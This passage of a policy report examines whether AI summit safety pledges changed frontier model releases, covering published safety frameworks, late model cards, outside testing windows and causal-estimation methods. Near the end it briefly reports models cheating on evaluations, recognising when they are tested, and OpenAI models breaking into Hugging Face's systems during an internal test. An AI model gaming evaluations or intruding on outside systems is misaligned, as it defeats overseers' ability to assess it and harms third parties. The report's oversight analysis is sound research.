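| Related document only, as of December 2025 | IBM (a summary of its existing governance practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
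| Nothing published, as of December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The evidence for the first row is fairly strong. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post written when the pledge came out, summed up the common view as "Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google have safety plans and other companies don't". For the second row, a METR list dated 8 February 2025 names the first eight companies. METR may have added names later, but Wildeford, writing at the Paris summit, listed the same five companies as new.

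Nine frameworks appeared in the ten months after the Seoul summit, five of them by the time the Paris summit opened. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025 and still twelve in December.

This bunching is evidence that the pledge affected publication. If companies had been writing frameworks for their own reasons, some would probably have finished well after the summit. Suppose each of the nine had been equally likely to appear on any day from 21 May 2024 to 1 December 2025, a span of 559 days. The chance that all nine would arrive in the first 314 days, by 31 March 2025, is:

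(314 / 559)⁹ ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6 per cent

The calculation is only a rough guide because it treats the companies as independent, and they weren't. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that published technical reports on how to write and apply such frameworks. Companies may also have copied one another, and the ones most willing to publish would tend to publish first under any timetable. But the Forum linked its reports to the Seoul pledge, so the help it gave companies was partly a result of the pledge.

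Legal requirements do little to explain the bunching because most of them came later. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models dates from July 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, California's law requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it was signed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. Publicity around the Paris summit is harder to rule out as an explanation, since it might have led some companies to publish frameworks even if none had promised to.

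The frameworks do not show that any release date changed, since a company can publish one without holding back a model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, but not in those of Cohere, Magic and Nvidia. Three of the nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had frameworks before the Seoul summit. The pledge could therefore have led at most six companies to publish their first rule for stopping a release: Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI.

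Assessments stricter than METR's count gave poorer results. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project reported that most of the original signatories had not kept every part of the promise, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. Meta and xAI had each published something, but the Midas Project judged the contents, whereas METR had only checked that the documents existed. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks in detail and found a median of about 18 per cent. They calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among its peers would score 54 per cent.

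METR's count of twelve out of twenty appears to have held into 2026. Stelling and colleagues still assessed twelve frameworks in their March 2026 revision. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks, but all five were already among the twelve. The institute linked this work to approaching compliance deadlines in American and European law. A new or improved framework from mid-2025 onwards is therefore weak evidence that the pledge had an effect, because the company may have needed one to comply with the law.

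A company that hasn't published a framework may still have to test its models before release. Three of the six signatories with nothing published are Chinese. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes rules, in force since August 2023, that require providers of generative AI that could sway public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A company such as Zhipu AI could therefore break its Seoul promise and still have to wait for its model to pass before releasing it. These assessments deal mainly with content and security rather than catastrophic risks.

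### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most closely documented dispute over whether a signatory kept its promises concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model, labelled "experimental", on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks by meaningful margins, but did not publish a model card that day.

On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental. TIME later reported her explanation that Google meant to release such models in a limited way, gather feedback and publish a model card when the finished product launched. But Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users only days before she spoke to TechCrunch.

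Nolan and Kahn wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (9 April 2025) that Google had not answered their questions about whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model. Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate.

Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after release. Journalists disagree about whether it had six or eight pages but agree that it contained little about safety. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by a campaign group that wants to halt frontier development, notes that the card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, 34 days after release, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. In it, Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous, and referred to outside testers without naming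 them. A longer technical report followed in late June.

On 29 August, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter in which 60 members of the UK parliament, from several parties, accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul pledge. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the government bodies and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates of their tests.

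Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It told TIME that its models go through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other testers. But it also said that it had given UK AISI the model only after the release on 25 March, so the institute's work could not have delayed that release.

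Whether Google broke the pledge depends on which promise is at issue. The signatories promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and limits, but the text gives no deadline. Google's report came three weeks late but still satisfies the literal wording. Many people would take a promise to report on a model to mean reporting by the time others can use it, since that is when they need the information. A company that intended something else could have said so when it signed, for instance by promising a report within two months of release. A practical argument against requiring the report on launch day is that testers may have to rush their work if the launch date is fixed.

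Signatories also promised, in paragraph I, to assess risks before deployment. Google says that it ran its own tests before release, and nothing published contradicts this. Signatories agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so UK AISI's late access is not clearly a breach. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the spirit of the paragraph. The pledge specifically mentions companies' home governments as evaluators, and AGORA's copy of the text defines a home government by the location of a company's headquarters. Google's home government is therefore the American government, although Google DeepMind is based in London.

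PauseAI's strongest case concerns paragraph VIII, which commits signatories to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. Google could have met this by writing that no government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Instead it left direct questions unanswered in April and confirmed the facts to TIME at the end of August, 157 days after release. The paragraph sets no deadline, so one could argue that Google still complied, but the delay is hard to reconcile with a promise of transparency.

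Whether Google complied is disputed, but the effect on the release date is clearer. Google did not hold the model back for a finished report or for UK AISI's tests. Waiting for the first model card would have delayed the release by at most 22 days, and waiting for the detailed results by at most 34, since staff would presumably have written faster with a launch waiting on them. These figures roughly indicate how much a reporting promise with a deadline might have delayed this model. The actual promise had no deadline and did not delay the release.

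### Other late and missing reports

Other companies' safety reporting also had delays or gaps. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published a safety report 22 days later, although the company says it tested the tool rigorously before release. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was, according to Nolan, about as brief as Google's first one. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had not published a safety report for it by the end of August, according to TIME.

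OpenAI also announced that it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1, because this was "not a frontier model" and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul text covers only frontier models, so a company can fairly leave out a model that is weaker than its own best, but the company also decides which of its models count as frontier. xAI appears to have had no similar excuse for Grok 4, which it presented as its leading model, so its missing report is a more serious lapse than OpenAI's.

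Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that companies which cannot keep such basic promises are "clearly releasing models too quickly". Late reports alone do not establish that, because a report can be late for two reasons. The tests may be unfinished, which would mean the company released the model before it knew the risks. Or the company may have finished the tests but not yet written them up, and both Google and OpenAI claimed to have tested before release. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened until the report appears, and often not even then, since a report need not give the dates of the tests.

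These cases are also a biased sample. Journalists write about missing reports but seldom about those published on time, so the cases cannot show how often companies report late.

### What a score of 53 per cent measures

Wang and colleagues counted more systematically, but they studied commitments made to the White House rather than at the summits. They assessed sixteen companies that had signed between July 2023 and July 2024, and broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports the results of its safety evaluations. A company scored a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence that it met the indicator.

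Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Scores averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77 per cent. Apple, which had signed last, scored lowest with 13 per cent.

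All sixteen companies publicly reported what their models could do. The researchers attribute this partly to market incentives, because capabilities help sell a product. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations. The other eleven left out information that a reader would need to judge their models' safety.

The researchers scored what companies disclosed rather than what they did, so the average does not show that voluntary pledges are about half effective. A company would lose points for not disclosing how it protected its models, even if it protected them well, and would gain points for disclosing a practice it had followed for years.

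Fourteen companies received full scores on the commitment to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. Several received them because they made no models that produce audio or images, so the commitment could not have changed what they did.

The study also has no comparison group. All sixteen companies had signed, and the researchers did not measure what they had disclosed before signing. The seven that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring ended, so signing earlier may not explain the gap. The researchers suspect a selection effect, in which the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

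The study by Wang and colleagues has even less bearing on the summits. Six of its sixteen companies, including Apple and Adobe, never signed the Seoul pledge. Its evidence also stops six weeks before the Paris deadline, so it misses most of the frameworks that the pledge may have prompted and all of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of its indicators records when a company released a model or whether it waited for anything first. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did differently because of it. Signatories of the Seoul pledge have not had to report this.

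### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also publish everything on time and later withdraw the part that mattered most for releases. Anthropic did something close to this in February 2026, when it left its earlier promise to pause out of version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Two months earlier, METR had used version 2.2 to list Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting both development and deployment. The number of frameworks with conditions for halting deployment may therefore have since fallen below nine.

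The promise Anthropic withdrew resembles the one in paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, to withhold a model if no safeguards can bring its risk below the threshold. Anthropic's main argument is that less careful rivals would carry on regardless. That may be a sound reason for changing the policy, but paragraph IV contains no exception for it. On a plain reading, Anthropic's policy now commits it to less than the pledge it signed.

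Anthropic's defence relies on the clause that lets signatories change their approaches if they disclose the change and their reasons, which Anthropic did. If that clause covers the promise not to deploy, Anthropic complied with the pledge even though it dropped the promise in it that was most likely to delay a model's release.

Critics can reply that, on a stricter reading, the clause lets companies change their methods but not the pledge's outcomes. A company could change how it measures a threshold or replace one safeguard with another, but giving up the commitment to stop when every safeguard fails looks more like a change to the outcome. The stricter reading is closer to what most people would have understood in Seoul, where the UK government's press release emphasised the promise not to deploy. But the wording favours Anthropic, and no one has the authority to settle the question. If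 Anthropic's reading is right, any signatory can end its promise under paragraph IV by announcing that it has changed its mind.

No one has shown that the revision changed a release date. Showing this would require a model that Anthropic released under version 3.0 but would have held back under version 2.2 because its risks were too high and its safeguards inadequate. Even then, version 2.2 might not have stopped the release, given its footnote about competitors' safeguards. A company may also hold back a model when no written rule requires it to.

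Checking a particular launch also requires the version of the policy that applied at the time. METR's list shows that Anthropic published version 1.0 in September 2023 and 2.0 in October 2024, followed by two smaller revisions and then 3.0. Versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 followed by May 2026, and 3.4 came later. Anthropic's promises for a model released in January 2026 were materially different from those for one released in March, but a count of published frameworks would not show the difference.

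In a July 2026 assessment, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework that included commitments to outside audits, but urged the company to reverse the retreat it had made in version 3.0. Both judgements can be right, because a framework can give outsiders more information about how a company assesses its models while doing less to stop the company from releasing them.

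## Whether outside testers got models before release, and for how long

Outside testing is harder to check than publication because companies usually give testers access in private, and the public learns of it only if the company or the tester mentions it. But outside testing matters more for release dates, because a company that waits for the tests has to delay its launch if they run late.

Some companies had offered early access before the first summit. In June 2023, five months before Bletchley, Sunak announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would let British researchers examine new models early, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. A UK government press release from that November, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, listed Google DeepMind among the institute's partners. Some of the access after Bletchley may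 therefore have continued an arrangement these companies had already accepted.

### The dispute of spring 2024

In its third progress report, dated 5 February 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that it had begun testing advanced AI systems before deployment. That spring, however, Politico reported that most of the leading companies were not taking part. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, relaying the story, said that only Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. It said Anthropic had released Claude 3, which it called the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving the institute any time to test it.

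The companies mostly explained their conduct rather than denying it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules, although the United States and Britain had agreed to work together on testing. Other people at the companies worried that testers might leak trade secrets or that testing could slow releases. The worry about delays suggests that at least part of the industry saw them as a reason to avoid outside tests.

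The Center for AI Safety concluded that companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. In May the Ada Lovelace Institute repeated that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access UK AISI had requested, but its source was recent press coverage, so this is not independent confirmation. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a House of Commons committee found that UK AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before deployment. The committee asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused, contrary to the agreement made at Bletchley.

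It was unclear what that agreement was. One reader of the newsletter suspected that the commitment had never existed and that journalists had repeated a misunderstanding. Another thought the companies had probably made some verbal agreement and broken its spirit, but said it would be wrong to accuse them of breaking written promises. The newsletter's editors then revised their opening paragraph to describe the evidence more carefully. The chair's statement from Bletchley supports the second reader's caution, since it does not commit any company to hand over a model.

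A participant in another online discussion reported hearing privately, from people at UK AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that Politico's story was badly wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing unreleased models. According to this account, nobody could correct the story in public because information about unreleased models is secret. This is anonymous hearsay and deserves little weight, although such secrecy would make a mistaken story hard to correct. UK AISI's February report is consistent with either version, because access to one company's models would have been enough for the institute to begin testing.

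If the newsletter's account of Claude 3 is right, Anthropic had no British tests to wait for, so the Bletchley understanding did not delay the model's release in that way.

### Access since the summer of 2024

The American government's testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. That total appears to combine tests done before and after release, and NIST did not give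 separate figures. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers could see what the models can do without them. Details of the May agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, according to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*.

UK AISI's own totals have the same limitation. Before it was renamed, the institute reported "several pre-deployment tests" in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. After about two years of work, it had evaluated more than 30 models, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It had shared most of its results only with the government and the companies, so it may have tested models for which no British test was published.

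When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic had decided not to make Mythos public because it could find and exploit security flaws. The tests therefore came before any release, but Anthropic was not holding back a launch until they finished.

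In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that directs American agencies to seek voluntary testing agreements with developers. Agencies would get up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to organisations outside the government, according to iTnews. Such releases could include limited previews as well as public launches. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the government gained no power to approve or block a launch. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. If testing windows lengthened after the order, the cause might be American policy rather than a summit pledge.

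UK AISI then lost some of its access. In a letter published in September, it said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

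*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days and stresses that UK AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model. In October, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A company that complied with the White House request would not clearly have broken the Seoul pledge, since the pledge asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

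### How long the testers had

The most useful public list of testing windows is *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen. It quotes system cards and testers' reports, and includes only models with a disclosed testing period, whether exact or approximate. Miclchen compiled it with help from an AI model, then spot-checked and corrected it, so some entries could be wrong. The table below sorts the entries by date. The third column shows the number of days between the start date and the release date, where the list gives both. The fourth shows how long the testing reportedly lasted.

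| Model and release | Outside testers | From first access to release | Reported length of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Recruited experts | About 7 months, counted from the start of recruiting | Not stated |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Recruited experts | About 2½ months, inferred | Not stated for individual testers |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 15 days | 12 days |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days |
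| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Mostly within one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 days | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Not stated | Two weeks |
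| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | At least 11 days | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | Not stated | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | Not stated | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days |

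The list also includes Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside groups could query for "a number of weeks" in early 2024. The list has no entry for Meta, xAI or any of the Asian signatories.

The testing windows in the table fall from months to days, but some of the drop between GPT-4o and o1 may come from a change in what the figures measure. The first two rows cover whole programmes in which OpenAI brought in many experts at different times, while the later rows mostly cover one organisation's work. A programme lasts longer than most participants' work on it.

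Comparisons are fairer when they follow the same tester and the same company over time. METR tested OpenAI's o1-mini for 12 days, GPT-4.5 for 7, o3 and o4-mini for at least 15, GPT-5 for about 21 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for about 14. UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8 days with Opus 4.5 and 3 working days with Opus 4.6. Neither series shows a steady decline, but testing windows appear to have been short for some time before testers complained in 2026.

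Researchers who looked at the wider evidence reached a similar view. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reported that outside evaluators still get days rather than weeks, although some recent evaluations had lasted longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that access had rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). That article, published three months after the last row in the table, gave no figures for particular models, so it's unclear how widespread the change was.

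Two documents offer a rough standard of 20 working days for outside testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least that long as appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, describes 20 working days as often necessary for substantially new systems. METR received GPT-5 exactly 20 working days before its release, though METR's testing took only three weeks. None of the testing times in the table reaches 20 working days.

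Charnock and colleagues argue that a longer testing window lets evaluators design tests for the model in question, repeat them and fix their own mistakes. Without that time, testers may miss a dangerous ability or see one that isn't there. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, for example, and a second two days later. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

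No public evidence shows that Apollo asked Anthropic to wait, but the launch evidently did not depend on Apollo's verdict. This is more informative about release dates than the length of the testing window is. Anthropic described the arrangements for testing Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

### GPT-4's seven months

The longest well-known gap in the table is for GPT-4. OpenAI released it in March 2023, more than seven months before the first summit, at Bletchley, so no summit pledge can have lengthened the gap. GPT-4 also shows that a company could spend a long time preparing a frontier model without having made a summit pledge.

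It is unclear how much of that time went to safety testing. The Financial Times put GPT-4's testing at six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. miclchen quotes OpenAI as saying that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, but the quote doesn't show how long any expert had access.

The release gap is even harder to establish because it depends on when the model was ready. Even if the main training run had ended by August 2022, the model may not have been ready to sell. Companies usually then train a language model on people's ratings of its answers. This teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so the same work makes the product better and safer. By some accounts, OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 with this extra training months before release, but it was clearly worse than the released version.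 Epoch AI, an AI research group, notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement.

GPT-4's release gap depends heavily on when the model is considered ready. It came out on 14 March 2023. If OpenAI could have released it on 15 September 2022, the gap was 180 days. If the product was not good enough until 14 February 2023, the gap was 28 days. These ready dates are hypothetical, but both are consistent with the public record. Using GPT-4 as a baseline for how long companies waited before they made the pledges therefore means choosing between figures that differ more than sixfold.

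### The charge of rushing

The Financial Times reported that testers had "days" with o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved told the paper that testing had become less thorough and lacked resources, and sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. METR had o3 for 15 days by OpenAI's count and thought this was short, writing that it had done the work "over only three weeks". Other testers may have had less time, so METR's account doesn't necessarily conflict with the Financial Times report.

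The newspaper's sources also criticised what OpenAI tested. The company had said it would fine-tune models, or train them further on specialised data, to find out how dangerous they could become if misused, for example to develop biological weapons. It had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee objected to testing checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model, because developers keep changing the model afterwards.

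OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said automation had made testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that there is no standard requirement to fine-tune models for tests, and said it follows best practice and discloses what it does.

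A week of testing in 2026 may cover more than a week in 2023, because a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But outside testers benefit only if the company lets them run enough tests. Axios reports that they often share a single connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can run large evaluations. Automation also would not have solved Apollo's problem with Opus 4.6, where the slow part was developing the experiments.

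Testers may also have more to do. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and recognise when someone is testing them. Testers then have to work out whether a good result reflects the model's ordinary behaviour, which could easily take up the time saved by automation. OpenAI has not published enough data to show whether its shorter tests find as much as its longer ones did.

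### What the dates leave out

The time between access and release is only an upper limit on how long testers had to evaluate a model. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its release, but Charnock and colleagues said it had less than a week to evaluate the model. Apollo also indicated that it had less time to test Opus 4.6 than the period between access and release. Testers may have to set up their tools first, and they usually need to report their findings some days before launch for the company to act on them. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release.

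A test's usefulness also depends on which version of the model the testers get. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI received an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. If the developer later improves a model's abilities or changes its safeguards, a longer test of the old version may be less useful than a shorter test of the final one. A company can lengthen the testing window by handing over a model sooner, but that version will usually be less finished.

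Models also differ in how much testing they need. Charnock and colleagues suggest that access to a model's answers, with little technical information, may be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capability calls for more. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max belonged to the same family as GPT-5, so two weeks of testing instead of three doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI or METR took less care. Frequent updates also make long testing windows harder to fit in. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, and a window of 20 working days would have taken up 28 of those days.

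The table lists only reported testing periods, so it omits undisclosed tests and models that had no outside test. It also has no entries of zero days, although UK AISI, by the accounts above, had no time with Claude 3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. An average of the table's figures would therefore overstate how long a typical frontier model spent with outside testers, unless many companies are keeping longer tests secret.

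Some testers now think the weeks before a release are the wrong period to concentrate on. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued in July 2026 that a sufficiently capable model could cause harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case at greater length, arguing that testers who examine only the final version cannot see what earlier versions did inside the company or how well its staff monitored them. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

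In September 2026 Sam Altman promised something close to this at OpenAI. In November the company announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors", but researchers found the terms much narrower than the promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. If such arrangements spread, the length of the testing window will become a less useful measure, because an assessor who works with a company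 all year has no clear start date for testing a particular model.

### Shorter windows and the effect of the pledges

If the pledges had lengthened outside testing overall, later models should have spent more time with testers than earlier ones. The available figures don't show this, and testers' accounts suggest that later models got less time. This evidence counts against the version of the checks view in which the summits brought progressively longer tests, and it is consistent with the competition view's prediction that outside tests must fit into a company's existing timetable.

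They don't rule out a positive effect, because windows might otherwise have been shorter still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers had 20 days with a company's models before it made a pledge and 8 days afterwards, during a period when competition grew fiercer. If they would have had only 3 days without the pledge, then:

Observed change = 8 − 20 = −12 days

Effect of the pledge = 8 − 3 = +5 days

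A company might give outside testers 20 days with a model before making a pledge and 8 days with a later model. If it would have given only 3 days without the pledge, the pledge lengthened the window by 5 days even though the window shrank by 12. If it would have given 8 days anyway, the pledge had no effect. The public record would look the same in either case.

The summits may have increased the number of models tested more than the time spent on each. Before 2023 Britain had no institute that could test a frontier model, and within about two years UK AISI had evaluated more than 30. It is hard to say how many of those tests depended on a summit pledge, because of the June 2023 offer of access and the separate American agreements.

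A longer testing window would not necessarily mean a later launch. UK AISI spent eight days testing Claude Opus 4.5, starting on 13 November, and finished a few days before Anthropic released the model. The tests caused no delay if Anthropic's own preparations continued until the launch, but they may have delayed the release by more than a week if those preparations were already complete when testing began.

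## How to estimate when models would have been released without the pledges

Economists and medical researchers regularly estimate what would have happened without a law or a drug, and at least five of their methods could apply to model releases. No published study appears to have used any of them on the summit pledges, so the figures in the worked examples below are invented unless the text names a source.

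Most of these methods rely on release gaps, but ready dates are unpublished and the obvious substitutes for them are poor. Epoch AI lists both a publication date and a release date for the models it tracks. For OpenAI's o3, these are 20 December 2024 and 16 April 2025, so treating the first as the ready date gives a release gap of 117 days. For GPT-5, both dates are 7 August 2025, which gives a gap of zero, even though METR had received the model 28 days earlier. OpenAI may have announced o3 long before it was ready for release, and may have had GPT-5 ready for some time before announcing it.

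Random errors in the ready dates would only make an estimate less precise, but a systematic error could make the pledges appear to have an effect when they had none. Suppose a company used to call a model ready when its product team had finished, but after signing a pledge it also waits for its safety team. The recorded gap between the ready date and release would shrink even if the pledge didn't change any launch dates.

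### Before and after a summit

The simplest method compares the average release gap in the year before a summit with the average in the year after. The difference equals the effect of the pledge only if the average would have stayed the same without the pledge.

It is hard to believe that only the pledges affected release timing in any period since 2023, partly because laws and policies changed at around the same time as the summits. The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, ten weeks after the Seoul summit, according to King & Spalding's *EU & UK AI Roundup* (2025). King & Spalding also expected the third draft of the EU's code of practice in the week of 17 February 2025, just after the Paris summit. Two months before the New Delhi summit, President Trump signed an order to limit the enforcement of American states' AI laws, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*. The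 EU measures could have lengthened the gaps between releases and Trump's order could have shortened them, whatever the companies had pledged.

Product cycles cause a similar problem. Epoch AI dates Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex to 5 February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 17 February and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 19 February. The New Delhi summit opened on 16 February, so a researcher who divided the data there would count the last two as post-summit models, even though Anthropic and Google had presumably done nearly all their work on them before it opened. Excluding models released in the first few months after a summit would help, but nobody knows how many months to exclude, and each exclusion shrinks the sample.

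### Signatories compared with other companies

A comparison group can remove changes that affect the whole industry. In difference in differences, a researcher measures how much the outcome changed for the companies that signed and subtracts the change for those that did not. Suppose the average release gaps, in days, were as follows:

| | Before the pledge | After the pledge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
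| **Signatories** | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| **Non-signatories** | 30 | 5 | −25 |

Estimated effect = −20 − (−25) = +5 days

Difference in differences suggests that the pledge lengthened signatories' release gaps by 5 days, because the gaps fell by 20 days but would otherwise have fallen by 25, to 35. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole 20-day fall to the pledge.

This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the pledge. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that the groups need not start from the same level. If cautious companies are more likely to sign and have always waited 30 days longer than others, the subtraction removes that selection effect, but it doesn't remove one that grows or shrinks. Suppose competition intensified and the cautious companies resisted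 it better, so that without a pledge their gaps would have fallen by only 15 days, to 45. The pledge would then have shortened their gaps by 5 days, even though the table would look the same.

The result also depends on whether the trends are parallel in days or in percentages. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) notes that the assumption may hold for one measure and fail for another. In the example, non-signatories' gaps fell by five-sixths. If signatories' gaps would have fallen by the same proportion without the pledge, they would have dropped from 60 days to 10, and the pledge would have added 30 days instead of 5. It is not obvious which measure is right for model releases.

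Researchers often check the parallel-trends assumption by looking at whether the two groups followed similar trends before the policy. Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often miss real differences, so passing one doesn't establish that the assumption holds. The check would be especially weak for the Bletchley summit, since companies had released few models of this kind before November 2023.

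### Companies that acted before they signed

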